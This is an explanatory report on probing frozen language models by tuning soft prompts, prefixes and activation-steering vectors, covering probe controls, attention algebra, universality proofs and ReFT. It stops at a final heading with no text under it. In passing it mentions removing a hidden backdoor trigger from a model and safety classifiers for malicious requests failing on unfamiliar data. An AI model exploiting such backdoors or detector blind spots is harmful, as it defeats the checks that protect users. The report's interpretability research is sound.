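# Activation and prompt tuning as probes of large language models

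## What it means to probe a model by tuning its prompt or activations

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which are learned in training and which nobody can read like a program. One way to study such a model is to keep the weights fixed and train a much smaller set of new numbers, which either go in with the prompt or change the values the model computes along the way. Suppose a few thousand such numbers are enough to make a model name the capital of any country, or pick out the verbs in a sentence. Sometimes this is because the model already held that knowledge, but the trained numbers may also have supplied part of the answer, and much of the work in this area tries to tell the two cases apart.

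### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token, the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) called the token's embedding. An embedding has 768 numbers in the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that is tiny by present standards.

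The embeddings then go through a stack of layers, 12 of them in this GPT-2. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between token positions. Every position computes three vectors from its current state: a query, a key and a value. The better a position's query matches another position's key, the more of that position's value it receives. In a model that produces text from left to right, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Each layer runs several of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel. The second part, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, treats each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the results, and multiplies by another matrix to return to the original size. The numbers between the two matrix multiplications are the layer's neurons.

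Neither part overwrites what came before. Each adds its output to a running vector at every position, the residual stream. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, layer $\ell$ computes

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

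leaving out a rescaling step. Here $h_0$ holds the embeddings and $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. Because everything is a sum, an experimenter can add a vector of their own to the stream at some layer, and all later layers will process it along with the rest.

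The values computed on the way, such as $h_\ell$, are activations. They differ from input to input, while the weights stay the same.

Training adjusts numbers to reduce a loss, which is a measure of how wrong the output is. For a language model, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token. The gradient is how the loss would change if each adjustable number increased slightly. Gradient descent moves every adjustable number a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. The experimenter chooses which numbers are adjustable. In a frozen model, the weights stay fixed and only the new numbers in the prompt or activations change. Computing the gradient for these new numbers still involves working backwards through the weights, so the weights affect the values the new numbers reach.

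### Diagnostic probes and their controls

The older way of asking what activations contain is to train a second model on them. A diagnostic probe is a separate classifier that takes activations as input and predicts some property of the text, for instance whether a word is a noun or a verb. In its simplest, linear form it computes

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(W_{\text{probe}}\, h_\ell + b_{\text{probe}}),$$

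and only $W_{\text{probe}}$ and $b_{\text{probe}}$ change during training. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, the standard critical review, traces the approach to work on word embeddings from 2015. Researchers commonly took high accuracy on new sentences to mean that the language model had learned the property.

If such a probe labels 97 percent of words correctly, the activations may well encode parts of speech. But they may instead encode little more than which word is at each position, and the classifier could have learned from its labelled examples that "walk" goes with "verb", an illustration from *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025). We cannot tell which is true from the accuracy alone. If the activations preserve all the information in the input, a powerful enough classifier with enough examples can learn any task from them.

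That last observation comes from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, who proposed a way to measure the problem. A control task keeps the same sentences and the same set of labels, but gives each distinct word a label at random and sticks to it: "walk" might count as an adverb wherever it occurs. Nothing about English predicts such a label, so a probe can only get it right by memorising the list. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

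$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

On activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model, a linear probe and a small neural network both reached about 97 percent accuracy on real parts of speech, but the linear probe had a selectivity of 26.0 points and the neural network only 4.5. The neural network had memorised almost the whole random list, so its accuracy on real parts of speech was much weaker evidence about ELMo.

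In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel and colleagues objected that the best possible solver of a control task is a pure memoriser. They also objected that the task is not much like language, because each word must keep the same label throughout, whereas "love" can be a noun or a verb in English. Belinkov adds that control tasks work for labels on words, which recur across sentences, but that it is less clear how to design them for properties of whole sentences. For example, learning a random label for one review would not help a probe label the next.

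The random-model control keeps the labels but trains the same probe on a network of the same design with random weights. The probe's accuracy on this network cannot come from anything the original model learned. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) ran this comparison on an older kind of network. They found that untrained networks did surprisingly well when the classifier had plenty of labelled examples, apparently because it could memorise configurations of neighbouring words. Their result is a good reason to distrust any probing accuracy reported without a baseline. The two controls can also disagree. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found that one probe ranked best of three on the random-model control and worst of three on the control task.

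Even a probe that passes both controls does not show that the model uses the information the classifier finds. Belinkov points out that the classifier and the language model are trained separately, for different purposes, and that the procedure does not test for such use. Barez and colleagues give the example of information left over from earlier processing, which remains in the activations although no later layer uses it.

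### Training a few numbers inside the model

The alternative is to do without the separate classifier and let the frozen model produce the answer. Write $\theta$ for the frozen weights and $\varphi$ for the new numbers. Given examples of inputs $x$ with correct answers $y$, the experimenter looks for

$$\min_{\varphi} \sum_{(x,\,y)} -\log p_\theta(y \mid x;\, \varphi).$$

The formula is the ordinary training loss, except that we update only $\varphi$. We still read the model's answer from its next-token probabilities. We call $\varphi$ a tuned probe when we tune it to learn something about the frozen model.

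The tuned values can enter the model in several ways. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) trains soft prompts, which are vectors placed among the input embeddings as if they were extra words, although they need not match any word in the vocabulary. Prefix tuning trains extra key and value vectors for every attention layer. A steering vector $v$ is added to the residual stream, changing $h_\ell$ to $h_\ell + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (Stoehr, Du and colleagues, 2024) instead multiplies activations by a few scaling factors, which are meant to switch a model's continuation of "Rome is in" from "France" to "Italy".

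*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes steering vectors found by optimisation from those researchers compute directly. Researchers usually compute a vector by running the model on two contrasting sets of prompts and subtracting one set's average activation from the other's. Because this method doesn't search for whatever lowers a loss, a computed vector is a useful comparison for a trained one, though it can mislead in its own ways.

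The literature has not settled on a meaning for "activation tuning". *InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the phrase for retraining selected neurons of an image-and-text model to remove a hidden trigger, which changes the weights. *Don't Forget the Nonlinearity* (Yin, Yang and Wang, 2025) uses "activation-space tuning" for adjusting the nonlinear functions inside the network. *Representation Tuning* (2024) retrains the weights until the model's activations move towards a chosen vector, which removes the need to add the vector. "Representation fine-tuning", as *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (2026) defines it, does almost the reverse, training a change to the hidden activations and leaving the weights frozen. This report uses "activation tuning" to mean training a small change to a frozen model's activations, such as an added vector or a scaling factor, and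 refers to prompt tuning and prefix tuning by their own names.

All these methods are attractive as probes because they have no outside classifier that could learn the task. Li and colleagues made this argument for prefixes, but conceded that a prefix still learns from labelled examples, so it too can pick up part of the task on its own. This is the same problem that diagnostic probes have, except that the learning now happens inside the model, where the problem may be smaller but is certainly harder to see.

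### Three claims a successful tuning might support

*Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), a survey of prompting, describes how to turn a task such as sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable into next-token prediction. A template adds an unfinished sentence, "The movie is", after the review, "I love this movie." The experimenter then compares the probabilities of a few answer words and maps them back to labels. If "great" is more probable than "terrible", the review counts as favourable.

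An experimenter can put a soft prompt of 20 trained vectors in front of the review. With the small GPT-2, this adds 20 × 768 = 15,360 new numbers, while the model's weights, about 117 million of them, stay frozen. In an invented example, the model sorts 65 percent of unseen reviews correctly before the tuning and 90 percent after it. The experimenter then has to work out what this improvement shows about GPT-2.

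A successful tuning shows at least that the ability can be reached, since gradient descent found a setting of these 15,360 numbers that makes this network tell praise from complaint. Accuracy on unseen reviews is close to sufficient evidence for this, provided that the reviews differ enough from the training examples. If favourable reviews in the collection happen to be longer, or to mention certain actors, the prompt may rely on that instead. Diagnostic probes have this weakness too. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), classifiers that spotted malicious requests almost perfectly on familiar data missed most of them in other collections. A failed tuning is less informative than a successful one, because the model may be unable to do the task, or the prompt may have been too short, or the training may have got stuck.

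A stronger claim is that the model had the ability before the tuning. On this account, GPT-2 had already learned to separate praise from complaint by predicting web text, and the soft prompt only specified the question and the words to answer it in. Researchers call this elicitation. The rival account is that the prompt learned something from the labelled reviews. It might have learned only a small sentiment dictionary, in the form of vectors that make attention favour words like "wonderful" and "dull" and push the answer up or down accordingly. The prompt's 15,360 numbers are enough to store such a dictionary.

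Researchers disagree about whether to assume by default that tuning teaches a model a new skill or activates an ability it already has. *Model Whisper* (2025) groups prompt tuning and prefix tuning with the methods that teach a new skill. It describes only its own method, which trains on unlabelled data while the model is in use, as activating existing abilities. Training without labels does remove one way for answers to get into the trained numbers. But tuning with labels does not necessarily teach a new skill, since the same 20 vectors could either teach one or activate an existing ability.

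The random-model control helps here, but only partly. If the same soft prompt reaches 85 percent on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the apparent success doesn't come from what GPT-2 learned. If it does no better than guessing, the trained weights clearly matter, but perhaps only because they give the prompt orderly activations to work with. It may be hard to learn any task through a network with random weights, an explanation that Li and colleagues considered for their own results.

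The strongest claim is that GPT-2 ordinarily uses this information in the way the tuned probe does. Even if the elicitation account is correct, and the activations distinguished favourable from unfavourable reviews all along, GPT-2 may not use that distinction when it continues a review without the soft prompt. The soft prompt was trained to produce the right answer by any means gradient descent could find, so it could rely on a computation that the model hardly ever performs otherwise.

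The same goes for a vector added to the residual stream. If adding it reliably turns "terrible" into "great", the activations at that point influence the answer, which a diagnostic probe cannot establish. Barez and colleagues accept steering as evidence of causal influence but not as an explanation of the mechanism, because the added vector may affect several things at once or work through pathways largely unrelated to the model's usual ones. Ostermann and colleagues, who are largely enthusiastic about steering, also warn that changing a behaviour can give a false sense of understanding it.

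Evidence for the strongest claim therefore has to include runs without the tuned numbers. One can let GPT-2 continue reviews as usual, erase from its activations the distinction that the soft prompt drew on, and see whether the continuations get worse. In one such experiment that Belinkov reviews, removing grammatical properties that diagnostic probes had decoded very well did not necessarily harm the model's predictions much. Even that result is not fully conclusive, because a model can hold the same information in more than one place.

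## How a tuned prompt changes a frozen model's computation

### Training a soft prompt

A soft prompt begins as $m$ vectors, each the size of the model's word embeddings. The experimenter fills them with random numbers, or copies them from the embeddings of real words, and then repeats four steps:

1. Take some training texts and put the $m$ vectors in front of each text's embeddings.
2. Run the frozen model on the whole sequence.
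3. Compute the loss from the probability that the model gives to the correct answer.
4. Work out the gradient of the loss for the $m$ vectors only, and move them a small step in the direction that lowers it.

The same $m$ vectors go in front of every text.

Lester and colleagues ran this loop for 30,000 steps on T5, a family of Google models in which one stack of layers processes the input and a second produces the answer. The largest, T5-XXL, has 11 billion weights and embeddings of 4,096 numbers, so a prompt of five vectors has 5 × 4,096 = 20,480 trainable numbers. The frozen T5-XXL with a 100-vector prompt did as well on a set of eight language-understanding tasks as copies of the model with every weight trained. Even a single vector gave strong results on T5-XXL, but most of the smaller models needed more.

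A tuned prompt used as a probe can score zero because of the model's output format, whatever the model has learned about the task. T5 is originally trained to fill in missing stretches of text, and every output starts with a special marker, so the model never produces ordinary text. When Lester and colleagues tuned prompts for this version of T5 in a side experiment, the mid-sized models scored 0 percent on many tasks because they never produced a permitted answer. Some further training on ordinary text, without task labels, made prompt tuning work better at every size.

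### Word prompts, soft prompts and prefixes

Before soft prompts, researchers searched for prompts made of real words. AutoPrompt (2020), which *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) contrasts with its own method, looks for a string of trigger words that brings out facts or sentiment judgements. This kind of search is awkward because there is nothing halfway between two words, so a prompt can't be changed in small steps. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, five positions already allow about $3 \times 10^{23}$ prompts. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding the best word prompt is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. This worst-case result doesn't stop a search from finding useful prompts.

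Tuning a soft prompt means searching over continuous vectors instead of choosing among words, and the result can produce outputs that words cannot. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (2023), Petrov, Torr and Bibi gave LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, each of its 32,000 tokens in turn as a one-token prompt and got 24,426 different continuations. When they instead varied a single vector that didn't have to match any token, they found 46,812, and their search was not exhaustive.

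Prefix tuning trains keys and values for the extra positions in every attention layer. The model computes nothing at these positions and uses the trained numbers instead. In the small GPT-2, one soft-prompt position requires 768 trained numbers, and one prefix position requires 12 layers × 2 × 768 = 18,432. Li and Liang trained about 250,000 numbers for GPT-2 Medium, which has 345 million weights. Training the prefix directly was unstable, so they used an extra neural network to generate it from a smaller matrix, and discarded that network after training.

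The extra numbers clearly improved performance. In turning restaurant data into sentences, the prefix scored 69.7 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written texts on a scale from 0 to 100. A soft prompt of ten trained vectors at the input scored 62.2, and one of twenty scored 61.9, so making the soft prompt longer did not help.

Petrov and colleagues point out that word prompts, soft prompts and prefixes form a hierarchy. Any word prompt is also a soft prompt, made of those words' embeddings. Any soft prompt in front of the text is also a prefix, since one can record the keys and values that the model computes at the prompt positions and supply them directly. The reverse doesn't hold in either case. Because of this hierarchy, a soft prompt or word prompt placed in front of the text in a left-to-right model cannot do anything that a prefix cannot.

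### What a prefix does in one attention head

He, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, worked out exactly what a prefix does to a single attention head. Take one position in the text, with query $q$, and let $k_j$ and $v_j$ be the keys and values of the content, meaning the actual text without the prefix. Leaving out a scaling constant, the head gives content position $j$ the weight

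$$a_j = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_j}}{C}, \qquad C = \sum_j e^{q \cdot k_j},$$

and its output is the weighted average $o = \sum_j a_j v_j$.

Now add a prefix with keys $p_i$ and values $u_i$, and let $P = \sum_i e^{q \cdot p_i}$. The numerators for the content stay as they were, but every weight now has the denominator $C + P$. The share of attention that goes to the prefix is

$$\lambda = \frac{P}{C + P},$$

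so each content weight falls from $a_j$ to $(1-\lambda)\,a_j$. The new output is

$$o' = (1-\lambda)\,o + \lambda \sum_i b_i u_i, \qquad b_i = \frac{e^{q \cdot p_i}}{P}.$$

The head mixes its original output with a weighted average of the prefix values.

Suppose the text has two tokens, and the exponentials of their attention scores are 3 and 1. Their attention weights are then 0.75 and 0.25. A prefix with an exponentiated score of 4 takes $\lambda = 4/8 = 0.5$ of the attention, which leaves the two tokens with 0.375 and 0.125. The ratio between them is still 3 to 1, as it would be with any other prefix. Full fine-tuning can change this ratio because it can change the matrices that produce the queries and keys. Petrov and colleagues checked the first layer of a LLaMA model and found that a prefix left the relative attention over the text unchanged, as follows from the algebra.

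If the prefix has only one position, the vector it mixes in always points in the same direction, and only the strength $\lambda$ depends on the text. A longer prefix could mix in different directions for different texts, but Petrov and colleagues found that the distribution of attention over the prefix positions barely changed with the input. The effect is therefore close to adding a fixed steering vector, except that the original output also shrinks.

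Exponentials are never zero, so neither is $\lambda$, and no ordinary prefix leaves the frozen model exactly as it was. In *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) illustrate this by drawing prefix tuning as a curve that does not pass through the original model, whereas several other tuning methods start from it. An experimenter who compares a tuned prefix only with no prefix will therefore attribute to tuning some effects of having any prefix. An untrained prefix of the same length is a sensible second baseline.

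The share $\lambda$ also depends on the length of the text. If the exponentials for a longer text add up to 36 instead of 4, the prefix in the example gets only 0.1 of the attention. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) describes this as a trade-off in which a short prefix has little effect on a long text, while a long prefix takes most of the attention away from a short text.

### How attention in later layers can change

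The ratio stays fixed only as long as the head's queries and content keys stay the same. A prefix cannot affect them in the first layer, but it changes that layer's output, from which the next layer computes its own queries and keys.

Petrov and colleagues follow this through for two attention layers with nothing else in between. Let $t_i$ be the first layer's ordinary output at position $i$, and let $u$ be the value of a one-position prefix. The second layer then receives $x_i = (1-\lambda_i)\,t_i + \lambda_i u$. If $H$ combines this layer's query and key matrices, the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

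$$x_i^\top H x_j = (1-\lambda_i)(1-\lambda_j)\,t_i^\top H t_j + \lambda_i(1-\lambda_j)\,u^\top H t_j + (1-\lambda_i)\lambda_j\,t_i^\top H u + \lambda_i\lambda_j\,u^\top H u.$$

The first term is the original score on a smaller scale. The second is new and depends on the content at position $j$, so it can raise one word above another and may well turn a ratio of 3 to 1 into 1 to 3. A prefix cannot change how $t_i$ and $t_j$ interact, because that depends on $H$, which is frozen here but can change in fine-tuning.

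Experiments in *PrefixMemory-Tuning* confirm that prefixes considerably change the attention patterns of large language models, and that longer prefixes change them more. Prefix tuning still performed badly in these experiments, which is evidence against fixed attention as the cause of its failures. These results do not contradict the algebra of a single head, which takes that head's queries and content keys as given.

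### When the prompt's own activations depend on the text

In a left-to-right model such as GPT-2, tuned vectors at the front of the input cannot attend to the text that follows, so that text does not affect their activations in any layer.

RoBERTa, a 2019 model trained to fill in hidden words, lets each position draw on the text both before and after it. A soft prompt enters the first layer as the same $m$ vectors every time, but the prompt positions draw on the text in that layer, and from then on their activations differ from one input to the next. One can therefore test whether neurons at a prompt position in RoBERTa respond differently to favourable and unfavourable reviews, which would be pointless in GPT-2. T5 also reads its input in both directions, so the prompts of Lester and colleagues behave like RoBERTa's in this respect. The trained keys and values in a prefix, however, stay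 fixed in both kinds of model.

A soft prompt's position also affects what it can do. In GPT-2, a soft prompt placed after the text can attend to all of it. Petrov and colleagues exclude this case from their results and leave open whether prompts are more powerful in that position.

A prompt also influences the activations of the text, and a well-chosen one might make them more useful for the task. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025) tested this in *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*, using ordinary word prompts on GPT-2, RoBERTa and BERT (an older relative of RoBERTa). They wrote five prompts for each of four tasks: spotting toxic comments, judging sentiment, naming the topic, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They also tested five strings of random words and the text with no prompt. For each version, they combined the token activations into one vector, usually by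 averaging, and trained a diagnostic probe on it.

Relevant prompts did not consistently improve probe scores. On toxic comments and film reviews, probes on BERT's activations generally scored better with any prompt, including random words, while probes on GPT-2's activations scored worse with every prompt. RoBERTa's results depended on the dataset. In some cases, a prompt for the wrong task raised the score and a prompt for the right task lowered it.

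Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy also ran a control in which they computed separate vectors for the prompt and the text, then averaged them. On toxic comments, the differences between prompts nearly disappeared, staying within 0.03 points. The effects in the main experiment must therefore come from the model processing prompt and text together. But the study used handwritten prompts and small models that weren't trained to follow instructions, so tuned soft prompts might behave differently.

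The control also shows why a prompt can work without improving the activations in this sense. Adding the same vector to every text's activation doesn't help a linear classifier tell the texts apart, but it may still change the model's output, because the shift can cause later layers to produce a different kind of answer.

### Selecting a skill or learning a new one

Petrov and colleagues found evidence for such a shift in very small transformers that they trained themselves, so they knew exactly what each model had learned. They trained one model, with a single layer and four attention heads, on lists of digits, each followed by one of four continuations: the list in ascending order, in descending order, with 1 added to each digit, or with 2 added. Nothing in the input indicated which of the four to produce, so the model got each one right about a quarter of the time. Training a one-position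 prefix for one of the tasks raised accuracy on that task to between 90 and 98 percent.

Without a prefix, the attention layer's output at the last input digit had no visible relation to the continuation. With the four tuned prefixes, the outputs formed four separate clusters. Petrov and colleagues conclude that the attention layer probably works on all four tasks in parallel, and that the prefix pushes the activation towards a region where the next part of the layer selects one of the results.

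Another model, with one layer and one head, had learned only to sort in ascending order. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85 percent accuracy, while a one-position prefix reached 0 percent. The model had learned to attend to the smallest remaining digits first, and no prefix can reverse that order in a single layer.

A deeper model was trained on the same four tasks as the first. With a prefix of 12 positions, it could sort a list and then add 1 to each digit with 93 percent accuracy, although its training did not include that combination. But no prefix taught it to replace each digit with the number of times that digit occurs in the list, and accuracy stayed at 1 percent. A lack of trainable parameters doesn't explain the failure. In a four-layer model with the same training, a method that makes small changes to the weights reached 92 percent accuracy on the counting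 task, while a prefix with as many trainable parameters reached 0 percent.

Petrov and colleagues infer from such results that when prefix tuning fails on a task, the model probably lacks a skill the task requires. This inference is unreliable for real language models, as the T5 models with the wrong output format show. Inferring from success that the model already had the required skills is no more reliable, because the toy experiments show that a prefix can combine existing skills, but not that this is all it can do.

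### Proofs that prompts can produce almost any function

A series of theorems appears to contradict the toy experiments. The easiest to follow comes from Petrov and colleagues themselves. With a vocabulary of three words, there are 3³ = 27 ways to assign an output word to each possible input word. There are only three one-word prompts, so they cannot select all 27 assignments. A single trained vector can select any of them in a transformer built for the purpose. Each of the vector's three coordinates encodes the answer to one input word, and the transformer looks up the right coordinate.

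Other proofs extend this to continuous functions. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* proves that, for any margin of error, there is a transformer that can approximate every Lipschitz function from sequences to sequences within that margin, given the right prompt for each. (A function is Lipschitz if its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input.) *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) shows that a single attention head is enough to approximate any continuous function on a sphere. Each prefix position marks a point on the sphere and stores the desired output there, and the head averages the stored outputs, giving more weight to points near the input. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that one finite transformer can compute every computable function, given the right prompt for each.

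The order of the quantifiers resolves most of the apparent contradiction. Let $T_\theta(x; \varphi)$ be the output of a transformer with weights $\theta$ and prompt $\varphi$. The approximation theorems have the form

$$\forall \varepsilon > 0 \;\; \exists\,\theta \;\; \forall f \;\; \exists\,\varphi: \quad \max_x \, \lVert T_\theta(x;\varphi) - f(x) \rVert \le \varepsilon.$$

The weights may depend on the precision $\varepsilon$, but the same weights must work for every function $f$ of a given smoothness. In the proof, they are chosen to read answers out of the prompt, whereas someone studying GPT-2 has to use the $\theta$ that training produced. Petrov and colleagues note in their 2023 paper that the transformers in these constructions never need a new attention pattern, so the limit on a single head doesn't prevent them from working. The 2024 paper calls its models pretrained, but explains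 that they are constructed rather than trained. Hsu and Lai (2026), who prove a version for random weights in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, point out that training is not guaranteed to find the special weights used in the earlier proofs.

The theorems also give no practical limit on prompt length. For a sphere of dimension $m$, the prefix length that the 2024 proof shows is sufficient grows as $\varepsilon^{-(10+14m+4m^2)}$. With $m = 8$ the exponent is 378, so halving the error multiplies this length by more than $10^{113}$. Far shorter prompts can suffice for smoother functions and a different transformer. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) gives a length of order $\varepsilon^{-p/(2\beta)}$, where $p$ is the number of input dimensions and $\beta$ measures smoothness. With $p = 8$ and $\beta = 2$, halving the error only quadruples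 the length. But *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers* proves that the number of prompt vectors needed to memorise an arbitrary dataset through a one-layer transformer grows exponentially with the required precision.

The review *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) notes that the constructive proof for prefixes shows they exist but does not imply that training would find them.

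According to *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025), the number of separate items that a transformer can memorise through a prompt grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. This makes it less plausible that a short soft prompt memorises a large training set example by example. However, the result doesn't give the number of items that a prompt of a given length can hold, and a short prompt might still have room for a list of words for praise and complaint, which is much smaller than a training set of reviews.

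Yu and colleagues prove that the number of training examples must grow roughly in proportion to a word prompt's length for success on those examples to carry over reliably to new ones. They also prove that, with high probability, a word prompt much longer than the task makes the model give the same answer to all questions that have the same length and end in the same token.

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains the limits of prompting by how the model was trained. A network trained on many different tasks comes to behave like a Bayesian predictor, which starts from the mixture of tasks in its training data and uses the prompt as evidence about the current task. For example, a model trained only on sequences of flips from coins with different biases will predict heads after a prompt of mostly heads. But no sequence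 of flips will make an ideal predictor of this kind expect strict alternation between heads and tails, because no coin in its training behaved that way. Only a change to the weights would do that. The argument is weaker for soft prompts, because their vectors need not correspond to any sequence of flips and so can produce activations that no real sequence would.

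## How a tuned activation vector is trained and what it changes

Training a vector added to the residual stream can start from the unchanged frozen model, because adding a vector of zeros has no effect. This isn't possible with a prefix, which always changes the model's computation, even before training.

### Training a vector through the frozen layers

The experimenter chooses a layer $\ell$ and a set $P$ of token positions, which may cover the whole text or only its last token. At those positions the residual stream becomes

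$$\tilde h_{\ell,p} = h_{\ell,p} + v, \qquad p \in P,$$

and the later layers run as usual on the result. The training loop is the same as for a soft prompt, except that the gradient only has to reach back to layer $\ell$. The loss may score a known answer, as here, or reward good outputs, as in reinforcement learning. Since $v$ enters by simple addition, its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v} = \sum_x \sum_{p \in P} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \tilde h_{\ell,p}(x)}.$$

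Every term in this sum depends on the frozen later layers. If changing the stream in some direction doesn't affect the output of those layers, the gradient along that direction is zero and training never moves the vector that way. When the vector is trained on many texts, changes that would lower the loss on one text but raise it on another largely cancel. This can't happen with a single training text, so the vector may fit only that text.

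The same $v$ is added to the activations for every text, but its effect varies. For example, a neuron in the next MLP might respond only when a weighted sum of the activations is above zero. If we ignore the rescaling step, $v$ shifts this sum by the same amount for every text. A shift of 2 would turn the neuron on where the sum was −1 but not where it was −5.

Attention changes too. If we add $v$ at every position in GPT-2, and again ignore rescaling, each query in the next layer shifts by a fixed vector $a$ and each key by a fixed vector $b$. The score for position $j$ becomes

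$$(q + a)\cdot(k_j + b) = q \cdot k_j + a \cdot k_j + (q \cdot b + a \cdot b).$$

The terms in brackets are the same for every $j$, so they cancel in the softmax, but $a \cdot k_j$ remains. Suppose two tokens receive attention in the ratio 3 to 1. If $a \cdot k_j$ is 2.2 higher for the token with less attention, the ratio becomes 1 to 3, because $e^{2.2} \approx 9$. A prefix cannot reverse the ratio within a single head.

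### One vector, one per layer, or a low-rank edit

The smallest edit is one vector at one layer. In the small GPT-2, this vector has 768 trained numbers, as many as a single soft-prompt position. Training a separate vector for each of the 12 layers brings the total to 9,216 trained numbers.

*ReFT* (2024) introduced representation fine-tuning, which lets the change depend on the activation itself. In general, the change can be any trained function $\Phi(h)$ applied at chosen positions of a chosen layer. A steering vector is the special case $\Phi(h) = h + v$, and activation scaling, which multiplies instead of adding, is another. The paper mainly proposes two low-rank edits, which write to only $r$ directions of the stream. The table gives their sizes for a model with $L$ layers and activations of $d$ numbers.

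| Edit | Formula | Trained numbers | In the small GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vector at one layer | $h + v$ | $d$ | 768 |
| One vector per layer | $h_\ell + v_\ell$ | $Ld$ | 9,216 |
| DiReFT at one layer, $r = 4$ | $h + W_2^\top(W_1 h + b)$ | $2rd + r$ | 6,148 |
| LoReFT at one layer, $r = 4$ | $h + R^\top(Wh + b - Rh)$ | $2rd + r$ | 6,148 |

Rank 4 is a common choice, and *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) calls LoReFT at this rank a competitive baseline for steering.

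In DiReFT, $W_1$ maps the activation to $r$ numbers, and $W_2$ maps those numbers to a change in the activation. LoReFT instead replaces the activation's coordinates along chosen directions. The rows of $R$ are perpendicular unit vectors, $Rh$ gives the current coordinates along them, and the edit replaces these with $Wh + b$. For example, if there is one direction, $W$ is zero and $b$ is 7, LoReFT sets the coordinate to 7 whether it was 2 or 4. A steering vector that adds 5 along that direction would change 2 to 7 and 4 to 9.

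LoReFT grew out of the interchange intervention, a method for testing mechanisms. In an interchange intervention, the experimenter runs the model on a second text, copies some coordinates of its activation into the run on the original text, and checks whether the output changes as predicted. LoReFT keeps this formula but replaces the copied values with trained ones, which the model might never produce by itself.

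On four sets of arithmetic word problems, LLaMA-7B averaged 31.3 percent accuracy when a constant was added along the trained directions, 37.1 percent when the coordinates along those directions were reset to a constant, and 42.6 percent with full LoReFT. The larger LLaMA-13B scored 39.5, 47.4 and 49.6 percent. The comparison somewhat favours LoReFT, which had twice as many trained values as the constant edits and used settings chosen for it. But resetting beat adding with the same number of trained values, so the form of the edit probably matters as well as the number of values trained.

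LoReFT is a stronger edit than a fixed vector, but its successes are harder to interpret when it is used as a probe. Its term $Wh + b$ has the same form as a linear diagnostic probe, so LoReFT contains a small classifier that could learn the task from the labels. A fixed vector does not depend on the activation, so the frozen model has to do the classification, and tuning succeeds less often.

### Trained vectors and computed ones

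Most computed vectors are differences of means. With texts $x_i^+$ that have some property and texts $x_i^-$ that lack it, the formula is

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_\ell(x_i^+) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_\ell(x_i^-).$$

*Nudging Hidden States* (2026) steers models that answer spoken questions. It runs a set of questions with and without a prompt for step-by-step reasoning, averages the differences between the resulting hidden states, and adds that average to the model's hidden states on every test question. *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) uses only one pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate".

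Experimenters usually choose the layer and strength of a computed vector by looking at outputs, but they do not fit its direction to them. If the vector changes the answers as expected, the experiment has confirmed a prediction that could have failed. A trained vector is selected by gradient descent to change the answers it was trained on, so the informative tests are on other inputs.

However, a computed vector captures every average difference between the two sets of texts, relevant or not. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced such a difference. They computed vectors for ten concepts, once from texts with a natural mix of topics and once from texts of which about 90 percent came from one topic group. The skew lowered the steering score from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale from 0 to 2. Removing the topic's direction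 from the skewed vectors raised the score to 0.583, so the unwanted topic accounted for essentially the whole loss.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) reports that steering vectors are effective on average, but that their effects vary from one text to the next and are unreliable for many behaviours. A vector's average effect is therefore weak evidence about its effect on any particular text.

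### Making a model reproduce a given sentence

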